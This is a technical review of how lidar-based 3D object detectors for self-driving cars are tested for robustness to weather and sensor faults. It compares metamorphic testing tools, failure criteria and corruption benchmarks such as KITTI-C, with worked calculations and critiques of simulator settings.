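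Smaller errors in range come from strong sunlight, vibration or an inaccurate sensor. Li and colleagues convert each point to angles and a range, then change only the range, which keeps the point on its line of sight. In one version, they shift every point by a random distance of up to 4 cm at the lightest setting and 20 cm at the heaviest.

The benchmark by Kong and colleagues simulates motion blur by moving each point independently in all three directions. If one rotation of the sensor takes a tenth of a second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the sensor moves 2 m during the scan. Without correction, this real motion skews the scene, but it shifts points recorded a fraction of a millisecond apart by nearly the same amount. Independent noise makes every surface thicker. At the heavy KITTI setting, the flat rear of a car becomes a layer of points about 40 cm deep, which resembles a range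 measurement fault more than the effect of driving.

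## Test tools, their failure criteria and their results

Several research teams have built tools that alter recorded scans, run a detector on the original and altered scans, and count the failures. The published totals range from 342 to more than 180,000. These totals depend on how many scans each team altered, how strongly it altered them and what it counted as a failure, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable detector.

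### Weather and geometry in one tool

*LiRTest* (2022) introduced what its developers call the first automated tool for testing self-driving cars that use lidar. The tool alters lidar scans with simulated weather and with affine transformations, which change a scene's geometry, for example by rotating or stretching it. The developers used it to find errors in several 3D detectors and report that retraining the detectors on the altered scans made them more precise.

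Geometric changes need their own metamorphic relation. If a tester enlarges the whole scan by 10%, a car 3.9 m long becomes 4.29 m long, and its box should grow to match. A detector that fails on the enlarged scan probably relies on the usual size of cars. Relying on size is often sensible, and the failure is little evidence of how well the detector works in fog.

Rotation can also cause false alarms in testing. KITTI has labels only for objects in view of the forward camera, so a detector trained on it may never have learned to find cars to the side. Rotating a scan by 60° moves a car from straight ahead into this unlabelled area. The detector may then miss the car, which would count as a failure even though the detector wasn't designed to look there.

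The 31 lidar perturbations in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) include strong sunlight and missing beams as well as rotation and shear, which slants the scene. Testers who use such a mixed collection should report failures separately for each transformation.

*CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests object detection for cars that combine their own lidar data with data from nearby vehicles. It simulates rain, snow and fog, along with communication faults such as delays. The detector should output the same boxes before and after each change, with a criterion based on AP that allows for small shifts.

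Guo and colleagues also count a narrower failure, in which a car detects a labelled object from its own scan but misses it after adding data from other vehicles. This criterion excludes most unavoidable misses, because the car's own scan evidently contained enough information to detect the object. A tester can apply the same idea to a single lidar by checking whether any other detector finds the object in the same follow-up scan.

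Retraining on the altered data raised AP by an average of 6.7% across the systems that Guo and colleagues tested. Such gains are hard to interpret when the training and test scans come from the same simulator, because a detector can learn the simulator's quirks without getting better at handling real fog.

*LiRTest* also measured which neurons (the small computing units of a network) the altered scans activated. Testers usually count a neuron as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold, and define neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test activates. For example, if the source scans activate 6,000 of a network's 10,000 neurons and the foggy scans activate another 500, coverage rises from 60% to 65%.

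Higher coverage means the tests have put the network into states that the source scans didn't reach, but it isn't evidence of a fault. Fog changes the intensity of nearly every point, so it can activate new neurons even if every bounding box stays in place. A detector can also stop detecting a car because neurons that responded to it no longer do, which adds nothing to coverage.

*MetaLiDAR* (2024) reports the largest published total of inconsistent results, 181,547 across five detectors. Its transformations insert, delete or alter individual objects but don't simulate weather or sensor faults, so the total doesn't measure how well the detectors would work in fog or with a failed laser. *TauLiM* also uses a metamorphic relation to produce more varied test scans, because recorded scans contain few objects.

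Object insertion could still help with weather tests. A tester could place a car at the distance where simulated fog should start to hide it, then use the result as the source scan. The inserted car would need a realistic number of points for its distance, so a car copied from 20 m to 40 m should keep only about a quarter of its points. The car would also need realistic intensities, because fog and rain models use intensity to determine which points remain.

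### Errors within the sensor's specification

Even a lidar that works properly in clear air makes small errors. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, test whether such errors affect detectors. Their tool, SORBET, produced 15 altered copies of each of 3,769 KITTI scans, about 56,500 in total. The changes include:

- moving points by up to 2 cm, the accuracy that KITTI's creators give for their recordings (the sensor's own specification allows 5 cm);
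- removing one point in 10,000 at random;
- removing 60% of the points on each labelled object, as if it had changed from white to black, or adding 67%.

Pham and colleagues tested PointPillars, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN, TED and the detector from version 5.5 of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Voxel R-CNN and TED detect only cars. TED ranked highly on KITTI when the team chose it.

SORBET compares the detected boxes with labels, which a purely metamorphic test does not do, and uses the usual KITTI IoU thresholds. The table gives the change in the number of objects found, as a share of those found in the unaltered scans. The ranges in the second column cover three random distributions.

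| Detector | Moving points anywhere in the scan by up to 2 cm | Removing at most two points | Removing 60% of the points on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6.0–9.6% | 0% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 13.7–17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9–6.4% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0–3.1% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.4–6.8% | 2.5% | 20.1% |

TED changed least, but part of its advantage may come from its task, detecting cars. Pham and colleagues point out that cars are large, so small errors matter less for them than for pedestrians.

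The results for 2 cm shifts probably overstate the danger. Pham and colleagues found that the average IoU between detected and labelled boxes was only 0.7 to 0.8 on unaltered scans, so many boxes were already close to the minimum for a car to count as found. A box that is 68 cm too far forward on a typical car has an IoU of 0.703, which is enough, but another 2 cm lowers it to 0.696 and the car counts as missed. A detector could therefore move its box exactly with the shifted points and still be counted as missing the car.

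The recordings already contain the sensor's own errors, so adding independent errors of the same size makes the points about 1.4 times as noisy as those from the real sensor.

Some of the zeros in the results look suspicious. When Pham and colleagues shifted only the points on objects, using a uniform distribution, the number of objects found by PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED didn't change. With the other two distributions, which had the same 2 cm limit, the number changed by 246 to 533, depending on the detector. Pham and colleagues suggest that detectors also rely on points outside the labelled boxes, but this applies equally to all three distributions. An error in generating the uniform shifts would explain the difference better, and might also explain why TED's result was exactly zero in one of the tests that shifted points across the whole scan.

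One of the study's main findings is that removing as few as two points can noticeably reduce detection, but only PointRCNN and Apollo showed any effect. The number of objects PointRCNN detected changed by 17 out of about 13,000. That number also varied by four to seven between runs on identical scans, probably because PointRCNN selects some of its input points at random.

Apollo's count changed by 245 objects. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo adds up the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low, so losing one point can get a region discarded. This is plausible for borderline objects, but Apollo's output also varied between runs, by an amount they don't report.

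A second measure suggests that the variation was large. After at most two points were removed, 1,510 of Apollo's boxes had moved by more than 10 cm. When the points on the objects were instead shifted randomly by up to 2 cm, a much larger change to the scan, the number was only slightly higher, between 1,567 and 1,590. So most of the 1,510 boxes would probably have moved without any change to the scan. Comparing two runs on the unaltered scans would show how many.

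Removing 60% of the points on objects had a much clearer effect. Pham and colleagues took the 60% figure from an earlier study of how colour affects lidar, but they couldn't find exact losses for each colour and material, so they treat it as an assumption. Like the dark-paint transformation by Kong and colleagues, this change leaves distant objects with very few points, so some of the misses may have been unavoidable. Adding 67% more points had less effect, partly because it was a smaller change than the 60% loss, which would take a 150% increase to undo.

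Retraining helped only slightly. Pham and colleagues retrained the four academic detectors on a mixture of one-third original scans and two-thirds scans with 2 cm shifts. The number of changed detections fell by about 11% for Voxel R-CNN, 7% for PointPillars and 1% for PointRCNN. TED's detections had not changed under this type of shift even before retraining.

The study also tested how detection errors affect Trajectron++, a network that predicts the paths of other road users. Typical errors in an object's position changed its predicted path by less than 16 cm on average. A brief missed detection can matter more than a position error of a few centimetres. When Pham and colleagues replaced the position in a single frame with the one from the frame before, as a tracker might do after a miss, the predicted path moved by 1 to 2 m on average.

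### Counting failures in the car's own lane

Speth and colleagues developed a way to choose which failures to examine first. They began by interviewing industry experts about defects in lidar systems, and derived seven transformations from the answers. A company that must justify its tests to a safety assessor can therefore trace each transformation to a defect that an expert named. This is a better reason to include a transformation than ease of programming, although an expert may not know how strongly a defect changes a scan.

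The half a million tests used two datasets, and nearly 10% of them, about 48,000, failed the IoU criteria. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each failure would need about 8,000 hours to review them all.

Speth and colleagues reduce this number with criteria based on the expected lane of the ego vehicle, the car carrying the sensor. One counts a failure when another road user's box shifts out of this lane, which might make the car fail to brake for something directly ahead. Another counts boxes that shift into the lane, which could make the car brake for no reason. The "shift out of ego lane" criterion failed 342 tests, one for every 140 IoU failures. An engineer could review them in 57 hours.

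Much of the reduction comes from ignoring errors that would hardly affect driving. If a typical car is in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, its box has to move sideways 1.8 m for its centre to leave the lane and 2.6 m for the whole box to leave, whereas 29 cm is enough to fail the IoU criterion. The lane criterion also ignores parked cars that the ego vehicle will pass at a safe distance.

However, it can discard dangerous failures too:

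- **Errors in distance.** If a car is 30 m ahead and the detector places it 40 m ahead, the box is still in the lane. The two boxes don't overlap at all, so the IoU criterion counts a failure, but the lane criterion doesn't.
- **Objects about to enter the lane.** A pedestrian at the kerb or a car starting to merge is outside the lane in both scans, so missing either of them doesn't count.
- **Changes of plan.** If the ego vehicle is about to change lanes, a missed car in the next lane is as important as one directly ahead.

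A tester who adopts the criterion also has to decide how to treat boxes that disappear. Taken literally, the criterion doesn't count a missing box as a failure, because the box hasn't shifted, but the consequences are at least as serious as if it had moved to the next lane. The tester also has to account for the shape of the lane. On a bend with a radius of 300 m, the road 60 m ahead is 6 m to the side of a straight line from the car, so a test that assumed a straight lane would check the wrong part of the road.

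*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, by Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, compares two safety measures that are not limited to the lane, Planning KL divergence and the Object Criticality Model. Planning KL divergence measures how much the detector's errors change the path that a planning program produces. It can therefore capture a distance error or a missed pedestrian at the kerb, but the result also depends on the planner.

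The lane criterion ranks failures by their likely consequences, not their causes. A missed car in the ego lane may have lost all its lidar points to thick fog, while a missed car parked at the roadside may have kept nearly all of them. The second miss is better evidence of a detector fault, and the same fault could later cause the detector to miss a car directly ahead. A team with limited time could review the 342 failures by hand and use a program to search the other 48,000 for patterns, such as a distance or object type for which one detector fails unusually often.

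### Sorting failures by cause

A failed weather test can have three main causes. The detector may have missed an object that it should have found, the weather may have removed the information needed to find it, or the simulator may have changed the scan in a way that real weather wouldn't. A tester can separate them with the following checks:

1. **Repeat the test.** Run the detector several times on the same source and follow-up scans. If its output for the source scan varies, as PointRCNN's does, the failure may have nothing to do with the weather. If the simulator places raindrops or snowflakes at random, also generate several new follow-up scans.
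2. **Check the source detection.** Compare it with a label or inspect the scan by eye. If the box in the clear scan was a false alarm, losing it in fog is an improvement.
3. **Check the simulation.** Run the simulator with its severity close to zero and see whether the failure remains. Then apply the simulator's effects one at a time, such as dimming, deleting points and adding false ones, to find out which of them causes the failure. If a real sensor wouldn't produce that effect, the failure is a simulator artefact.
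4. **Measure what is left of the object.** Count its remaining points and run other detectors on the same follow-up scan. If one of them finds the object without also reporting many objects that aren't there, the scan still contains enough information.

If the failure passes the first three checks and the scan contains enough information, the detector is at fault. If the weather has removed every point on the object and every other trace of it, such as the gap the object leaves in the points behind it, the miss is unavoidable.

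Some failures fall between these cases. Suppose simulated rain leaves eight points on a car and all five detectors miss it. Eight points may be too few, or the detectors may share a weakness from training on the same clear scans. The tester can look in clear scans for cars with about eight points at a similar distance. If the detectors usually find those cars, the miss in the rain is probably a fault. Otherwise, the tester should record the cause as unresolved.

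Testers have to check the simulation before they count points, because a simulator can wrongly delete the points that would have made an object detectable. For example, the fog method by Hahner and colleagues hides number plates at the same distance as less reflective surfaces. If a car is 45 m away and visibility is 50 m, a count of zero points would suggest that the detector could not have found the car, but in real fog the sensor might still have recorded the number plate.

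LISA, the rain simulator by Kilic and colleagues, can produce failures from all three causes at a single rain rate. Suppose a detector finds three cars in a clear scan but misses all of them in simulated rain of 10 mm/h. The points on each car have a reflectivity of 0.2. The sensor has the same spacing as in the first example, so a car 10 m away has about 1,000 points.

| Distance of the car | Points in the clear scan | Points with almost no rain | Points at 10 mm/h | Cause of the miss |
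|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 250 | 250 | About 249 | Detector fault |
| 55 m | 33 | 33 | 0 | Unavoidable |
| 70 m | 20 | 0 | 0 | Simulator artefact |

The car at 20 m loses about one point, so the detector should still detect it. The car at 55 m disappears only when the tester adds rain, because its returns were already almost too weak for the simulated sensor to detect. The car at 70 m disappears even with almost no rain, because it is beyond LISA's range limit for such a dull surface. The original recording contains 20 points on this car, so the limit must be wrong for the sensor that recorded it.

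If a detector outputs a box for a car that wasn't in the source scan, the tester can delete the false points that the simulator added and run the detector again. If the box disappears, those points caused it, and the tester then checks whether real weather could have produced them. For example, a ghost object is an artefact if it appears only because the crosstalk transformation by Kong and colleagues moved points off the sensor's line of sight. If the box remains, the change in the original points caused it.

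The choice of simulator can change the test result. In rain of 10 mm/h, a car 30 m away with a reflectivity of 0.2 keeps nearly all its points in LISA but loses them all in the model by Goodin and colleagues. If a detector missed the car, a tester using LISA would blame the detector, while a tester using the other model would blame the rain. Only measurements from a real sensor in real rain can show which model is right.

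## Corruption benchmarks and which detectors degraded most

Researchers compare how well detectors cope by running them on the same altered scans and scoring their output against the clear-weather labels. They call each type of alteration a corruption. In all three large benchmarks that include KITTI, SECOND keeps more of its accuracy in simulated snow than any other detector. The most robust detector overall differs between benchmarks, partly because they apply different corruptions and partly because they measure robustness differently.

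### How the three benchmarks differ

Kong and colleagues apply eight alterations at three strengths to scans from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues apply 27 alterations, each at five strengths, to the same three datasets. Some of the alterations affect only cameras, and others change the objects themselves, for example by slanting a car's shape. Li and colleagues apply 25 alterations to KITTI alone, and 12 of them change only the labelled objects.

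| | Kong and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations for lidar-only detectors on KITTI | 8 | 19 | 25 |
| Strengths of each | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lidar-only detectors tested on KITTI | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy measure on KITTI | AP averaged over object classes | AP for cars of moderate difficulty | AP for cars, averaged over three levels of difficulty |
| Meaning of "corruption error" | Error relative to a baseline detector's | Share of clean AP lost | AP points lost |

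In this section, "corruption error" always has the first of these meanings.

Benchmark sizes can also mislead. Li and colleagues count 1,122,150 examples, but this includes 25 copies of every clean scan. The remaining 935,125 are altered scans, and the detector tests use only about half of them because the rest come from KITTI's training scans.

Two of the benchmarks contain a dataset named KITTI-C. Both versions start from the same 3,769 validation scans, but the alterations and scoring differ, so their AP scores can't be compared directly. In the version by Kong and colleagues, PointPillars' AP, averaged over several object classes, falls from 66.70 on clean scans to 35.77 in simulated snow, which is 54% of its clean AP. In the version by Dong and colleagues, its AP for cars alone falls from 78.41 to 36.47, or 47% of its clean AP.

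### Severity levels that don't match the weather

All three benchmarks simulate fog with the method by Hahner and colleagues, but their results for the same detector differ widely. SECOND loses 15.3 AP points in the benchmark by Kong and colleagues, 7.5 in the one by Dong and colleagues and 1.6 in the one by Li and colleagues. The different classes and difficulty levels may explain some of this, but the fog settings also differ.

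In the original fog model, the attenuation coefficient α and the backscattering coefficient β both depend on visibility, so thicker fog raises them together. Kong and colleagues raise only β with severity. They draw α at random from six values between 0 and 0.06, whatever the severity. The formula β = 0.046/V gives the visibility V that each of their β values would imply:

| Severity | β | Implied visibility | α at that visibility |
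|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.008 | 5.8 m | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.92 m | 3.3 |
| Heavy | 0.2 | 0.23 m | 13 |

The α values in the benchmark correspond to visibilities of 50 m or more, and an α of 0 means clear air. Taken literally, these settings mean that a scan in the heavy set could combine the backscatter of fog with visibility under a metre with no attenuation.

With the constants from the earlier fog example, the heavy setting would move every point farther away than a cutoff of 11 to 19 m, depending on α. Detectors could then find hardly any distant cars, but the seven detectors on KITTI keep 69% to 80% of their accuracy, averaged over the three levels. A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't confirm, is that the published numbers replace the 0.046 in the formula and are not values of β. The moderate setting would then be close to the original model, while the light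 setting would have about a sixth of the original model's backscatter and the heavy setting about four times the original's.

A tester can still use the fog scores to compare detectors fairly, because all the detectors process the same scans, but can't use them to determine the visibility at which a detector starts to fail.

Li and colleagues increase α from 0.005 to 0.1, which corresponds to reducing visibility from 600 m to 30 m. At the heaviest setting, the model's equations move every point beyond about 24 m into the fog. Many cars in KITTI are farther away, yet the detectors lose only 4.9 AP points on average. The fog in these scans was probably much weaker than the settings indicate.

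Their rain results have a different problem. They used LISA, the simulator by Kilic and colleagues, at five rates from 5 to 500 mm/h, and the average loss stayed between 25 and 27 points, although a hundredfold increase in rain should make some difference. One explanation they suggest is that KITTI records many points with zero intensity. LISA treats these points as returning no power and deletes them at any rain rate. On KITTI, 59% of the points on cars have zero intensity, compared with 10% of those on pedestrians, and the loss in rain is only 2.4 points for pedestrians.

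The same flaw affects the snow results, which also come from LISA. At the lightest snowfall rate, 0.5 mm/h, the loss is 26.9 points, almost exactly the same as for rain at any rate. The loss rises to 67.5 points at 50 mm/h, so the results at heavier rates do reflect an effect of snow. As with rain, a source scan made with LISA at a rate close to zero would separate the effect of LISA itself from that of the snow.

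### Two scores with different winners

Kong and colleagues give each detector a corruption error and a resilience rate. If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are its AP at the three severity levels of one alteration, the scores are

$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} (100 - A_l)}{\sum_{l=1}^{3} (100 - A_l^{\text{baseline}})}, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3}{3\,A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The baseline is CenterPoint, a 2021 detector that first locates the centres of objects. Lower corruption error and higher resilience rates are better.

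In snow, PointPillars averages 35.77 over the three levels, compared with 66.70 on clean scans, so its resilience rate is 35.77/66.70 = 53.6%. CenterPoint averages 48.56 on the same snowy scans. Subtracting each average from 100 gives errors of 64.23 for PointPillars and 51.44 for CenterPoint, so PointPillars has a corruption error of 64.23/51.44 = 124.9%. SECOND falls from 68.49 to 54.92, which gives it a resilience rate of 80.2% and a corruption error of 87.6%. By both measures, SECOND handles this snow much better than PointPillars.

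The scores disagree more when averaged over all eight alterations. The table includes two versions of Part-A2, a 2020 detector that estimates which part of an object each point belongs to. The anchor-based version adjusts preset boxes of typical sizes, called anchors, while the anchor-free version predicts boxes without them.

| Detector on KITTI | Clean AP | Average AP on altered scans | Mean resilience rate | Mean corruption error |
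|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A2, anchor-free | 76.28 | 62.45 | 81.9% | **82.2%** |
| Part-A2, anchor-based | 73.98 | 59.68 | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| PV-RCNN | 72.36 | 59.14 | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| PointRCNN | 70.26 | 58.64 | **83.5%** | 91.9% |
| SECOND | 68.49 | 56.81 | 82.9% | 95.9% |
| CenterPoint | 68.70 | 54.78 | 79.7% | 100% |
| PointPillars | 66.70 | 49.98 | 74.9% | 110.7% |

Anchor-free Part-A2 has the lowest corruption error, and PointRCNN has the highest resilience rate. Part-A2 loses more AP than PointRCNN (13.8 points compared with 11.6), but it starts 6 points higher and is still more accurate on the altered scans. On these figures, Part-A2 is preferable for use in a car. The resilience rate is more relevant to studying which design is least sensitive to bad data, although PointRCNN leads SECOND by only half a percentage point.

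Corruption error depends even more on clean accuracy for wet ground, an alteration that covers the road with up to 1.2 mm of water. On KITTI, every detector keeps between 99.99% and 102.2% of its accuracy on wet ground, so the corruption error just compares the detectors' clean errors. Anchor-free Part-A2 has the lowest wet-ground corruption error, at 75.8%. Wet ground makes up one eighth of the mean corruption error, so that share of the mean in effect measures accuracy in clear weather.

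The resilience rate measures the share of its accuracy that a detector keeps on altered scans, so it can favour a detector that was less accurate to begin with. On nuScenes, PointPillars has the highest mean resilience rate of five detectors (77.2%) but the worst mean corruption error (102.9%). Its average score on the altered scans is 33.5, compared with 37.9 for the high-resolution version of CenterPoint, which has a resilience rate of 75.3%.

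A metamorphic test is more like the resilience rate, since both measure a detector against its own results on clean scans. A team that ran only metamorphic tests might therefore choose PointRCNN over Part-A2, even though Part-A2 is more accurate on both clean and altered scans.

### Results by alteration and dataset

The next table gives the resilience rates on KITTI for every alteration except wet ground.

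| Detector | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Beam missing | Crosstalk | Incomplete echo | Cross-sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 68.5% | 53.6% | 70.6% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 56.2% |
| CenterPoint | 77.3% | 70.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 96.1% | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| SECOND | 77.7% | 80.2% | 71.8% | 79.1% | 98.1% | 86.5% | 70.1% |
| Part-A2, anchor-free | 76.1% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 99.1% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
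| Part-A2, anchor-based | 76.5% | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 97.0% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| PV-RCNN | 76.5% | 72.0% | 75.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% | 87.1% | 66.4% |
| PointRCNN | 80.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% | 80.9% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 77.9% |

PointPillars has the lowest rate in five of the seven columns and CenterPoint in the other two. CenterPoint exists in pillar and voxel versions. Kong and colleagues label the baseline "CenterPP" in their main tables, which suggests the pillar version, but in their appendix they use that label only for nuScenes. If the KITTI baseline is also a pillar detector, a pillar detector has the lowest rate in every column.

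The rates for incomplete echo look surprisingly high, given that it deletes at least 75% of the points on each vehicle. They are high partly because the average includes pedestrians, who keep all their points.

PointPillars also has the worst mean corruption error on the other two datasets, with 102.9% on nuScenes and 127.5% on Waymo. SECOND ranks fifth of seven on KITTI, second of five on nuScenes and fourth of five on Waymo. Its rank varies partly because the set of detectors differs between datasets. The nuScenes results include only pillar and voxel detectors, and the Waymo results add two point-voxel ones. PointRCNN appears only on KITTI, so its high resilience rate comes from a single dataset.

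The point-voxel detectors have mixed results in these tests. PV-RCNN++, a 2022 successor to PV-RCNN, is the best detector on Waymo by both scores, with a corruption error of 91.6% and a resilience rate of 84.1%. The original PV-RCNN beats CenterPoint on KITTI, but its corruption error on Waymo is 104.9%. On Waymo, it keeps only 60.9% of its accuracy in fog, the lowest rate of the five, but 98.6% in snow, the highest.

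Simulated snow reduces detector accuracy far less on Waymo than on KITTI. With the same simulator and three snowfall rates, detectors keep 88% to 99% of their accuracy on Waymo and 54% to 80% on KITTI. Both datasets use 64-beam sensors, so beam count can't explain the gap. The snow code by Hahner and colleagues needs adjusting for each sensor's calibration and intensity scale, and differences in this adjustment could be the cause. Until someone checks this, it would be unsafe to conclude that a detector trained on Waymo can handle snow.

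### Testing the proposed explanations

Kong and colleagues found that smaller voxels improved CenterPoint's results under every corruption. Their nuScenes tables partly confirm this. The high-resolution version has a higher mean resilience rate than the low-resolution one (75.3% compared with 72.5%) and does better on six of the eight corruptions. But the pillar version has a higher mean rate than either, at 76.7%. Smaller voxels seem to help within one design, but voxel size doesn't explain the differences between detector families.

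PointPillars might instead degrade because it doesn't divide space vertically. A false point above a car's bonnet falls into the same pillar as the car, and because the network keeps only the largest value of each feature, that one point can change the features of the whole pillar. A voxel detector would initially put the point and the car in separate cells. The crosstalk results fit this explanation. PointPillars keeps 90.0% of its accuracy on KITTI and 79.3% on Waymo, while every other detector keeps at least 93% on KITTI and 92% on Waymo. However, in Waymo's simulated snow, PointPillars keeps 92.3%, more than SECOND's 88.4%.

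Merging heights can also be an advantage. When Dong and colleagues add normally distributed errors to the coordinates of all points, PointPillars keeps 95% of its AP on KITTI, while the other five lidar-only detectors keep 74% to 80%. A point that moves up or down by a few centimetres stays in the same pillar but may cross into another voxel. The motion blur test by Kong and colleagues also moves every point at random, but PointPillars has no advantage in that test.

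Kong and colleagues suggest that point-based networks cope well with missing points because they already work from a sample of the points and combine information from neighbouring ones (local aggregation). They based this on networks that label individual points, but PointRCNN's results on KITTI are consistent with it. PointRCNN has the highest resilience rate for all three alterations that only delete points (beam missing, incomplete echo and cross-sensor). It always samples the same number of points, which may make it less sensitive to the number of points in a scan.

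When a scan contains false points, some of them take the place of real ones in the sample. In crosstalk, PointRCNN has the second-lowest rate on KITTI. When Li and colleagues scattered random points through the scene, PointRCNN lost 6.5 AP points, more than any of the other seven detectors. Their results for missing beams fit the explanation less well. When they removed up to 19 of the 64 layers of points, PointRCNN lost 3.5 AP points, again the most of the eight, although the differences were small. Kong and colleagues remove up to 48 beams, so PointRCNN's advantage may appear only in very sparse scans.

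Kong and colleagues suggest that training on sparse scans, like the 32-beam ones in nuScenes, makes a detector less sensitive to local noise, such as snow and motion blur, but more sensitive to losing points throughout the scan.

Their motion blur results seem to support the first part. Detectors on nuScenes keep 82% to 91% of their accuracy when the random movement is typically 20 to 40 cm along each axis, while those on KITTI keep only 70% to 75% at 4 to 10 cm. But nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so a box can still match despite a small position error that would make it fail KITTI's IoU threshold. This difference in scoring could explain much of the gap.

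Their snow results don't support it, because the average resilience rate in snow is 68% on nuScenes, slightly below the 71% on KITTI and far below the rates on Waymo.

In the cross-sensor test, detectors keep 46% to 58% of their accuracy on nuScenes, compared with 56% to 78% on KITTI and 63% to 73% on Waymo. Kong and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of training density when they trained CenterPoint on pairs of full and randomly thinned Waymo scans. Its corruption error fell by about 3% for missing beams and in the cross-sensor test but didn't change for snow or motion blur. Training density therefore seems to affect how well a detector handles lost points, but the effect in this experiment was small.

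Dong and colleagues point to training data as another explanation. In their tests, weather affects detectors much less on nuScenes than on KITTI, which they attribute to the rainy scans in the nuScenes training set. In simulated rain, CenterPoint keeps 95% of its accuracy on nuScenes, and PointPillars scores slightly higher than on clean scans. On KITTI, no lidar-only detector keeps more than 65%. KITTI's zero-intensity points could produce the same contrast if the rain simulator deletes them. Training a detector on only the dry nuScenes scans would help decide between the two explanations. If it still did well in simulated rain, the rainy training scans couldn't be the reason.

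### Whether the other benchmarks agree

The next table shows the share of clean AP that the six lidar-only detectors kept in the KITTI tests by Dong and colleagues, calculated from the published AP figures. The weather column averages the results for snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. The sensor column covers missing points, crosstalk and several kinds of position error.

| Detector | Weather (4 alterations) | Sensor (6 alterations) | All 19 alterations |
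|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 78.8% | 93.9% | 86.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 78.0% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Part-A2 | 70.5% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| PointRCNN | 73.4% | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| PointPillars | 63.5% | 95.2% | 83.5% |
| 3DSSD | 39.2% | 85.3% | 75.7% |

PointRCNN ranks fourth here, although it had the highest resilience rate in the other KITTI-C. In their text, Dong and colleagues give its loss as 13.61%, which would make it the most robust of the six, but their AP figures (80.57 on clean scans and 67.74 on altered ones) give a loss of 15.9%. The same calculation reproduces the losses they report for SECOND, PV-RCNN and 3DSSD, so the 13.61% is probably a mistake.

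PointPillars does best on sensor faults but second worst on weather, so a team worried about worn sensors and a team worried about snow could draw opposite conclusions about it from the same benchmark.

3DSSD, a point-based detector from 2020, does worst in both groups. It keeps only a third of its accuracy in snow, rain and strong sunlight. Dong and colleagues point out that 3DSSD and PointPillars were designed for efficiency, and suggest that designing for speed may reduce robustness. SECOND is a counterexample, because it has the best overall result in the table even though its designers introduced sparse convolution to save computation.

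Li and colleagues found yet another ranking. CenterPoint loses the least AP, 10.1 points on average, followed by SECOND with 10.4. PointRCNN loses 11.6, and BtcDet, a voxel detector that estimates the hidden parts of objects, loses the most at 12.2. PointRCNN's average excludes one alteration for which the paper gives no result. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, CenterPoint came sixth of seven on both scores.

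The choice of alterations explains some of the disagreement. Only 4 of the 25 alterations (snow, rain and two changes to the shape of objects) cause more than half of the average loss that Li and colleagues measured. A detector's overall rank therefore depends heavily on how it handles slanted and bent cars, which is a poor indicator of its performance in bad weather. For a metamorphic weather test, the results for individual alterations are more useful than the overall average.

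Whether more accurate detectors are more robust seems to depend on how robustness is measured. Dong and colleagues find that detectors with higher AP on clean scans also tend to have higher AP on altered ones, while Li and colleagues find that the more accurate detectors tend to lose more. Both can be true, as when BtcDet loses 2 points more than CenterPoint but starts 5 points higher, so it averages about 75 on the altered scans and CenterPoint averages 72.

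Differences between design families are smaller than those between individual detectors. Li and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors, which predict boxes directly, are more robust than two-stage detectors, which first propose boxes and then refine them. One-stage detectors lose 10.7 points on average and two-stage detectors lose 11.2, but CenterPoint, the best of the eight, has two stages. Dong and colleagues find no clear difference between one-stage and two-stage detectors, or between voxel-based and point-based ones.

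### The ranking in real snow

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors on recordings of real snow. SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND that also predicts the IoU of its boxes, had the highest accuracy, ahead of PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A2.

SECOND's result agrees with the simulations. On KITTI, it loses the smallest share of its AP to snow in all three benchmarks, which use two different snow simulators. Its lead isn't always large. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, SECOND and PV-RCNN have almost identical APs in snow (52.34 and 52.35), although PV-RCNN had the higher AP before snow was added.

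Part-A2's result agrees less well. In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, its anchor-free version has the highest AP in simulated snow and the second-highest resilience rate. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, Part-A2 ranks fourth of six in snow on both measures. Yang and Bos attribute its lower accuracy in real snow to the lack of anchors, which they believe give a detector useful expectations about the size of a car when the data are poor. But in simulated snow, the anchor-free version keeps 76.3% of its accuracy and the anchor-based version keeps only 69.4%, the opposite of what we would expect if anchors helped. The simulation may not match real snow, or something other than anchors may account for the difference between Part-A2 and the other detectors.

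Yang and Bos also suggest that voxels average out isolated snow points, while point-based detectors react to each one. This conclusion depends on classifying Part-A2 as point-based, as they do, but the other two studies that tested it call it voxel-based. Voxels alone can't explain SECOND's lead, because PV-RCNN uses them too, although the features it takes from raw points might reintroduce some of the noise. Running each detector with and without the snow points would test this.

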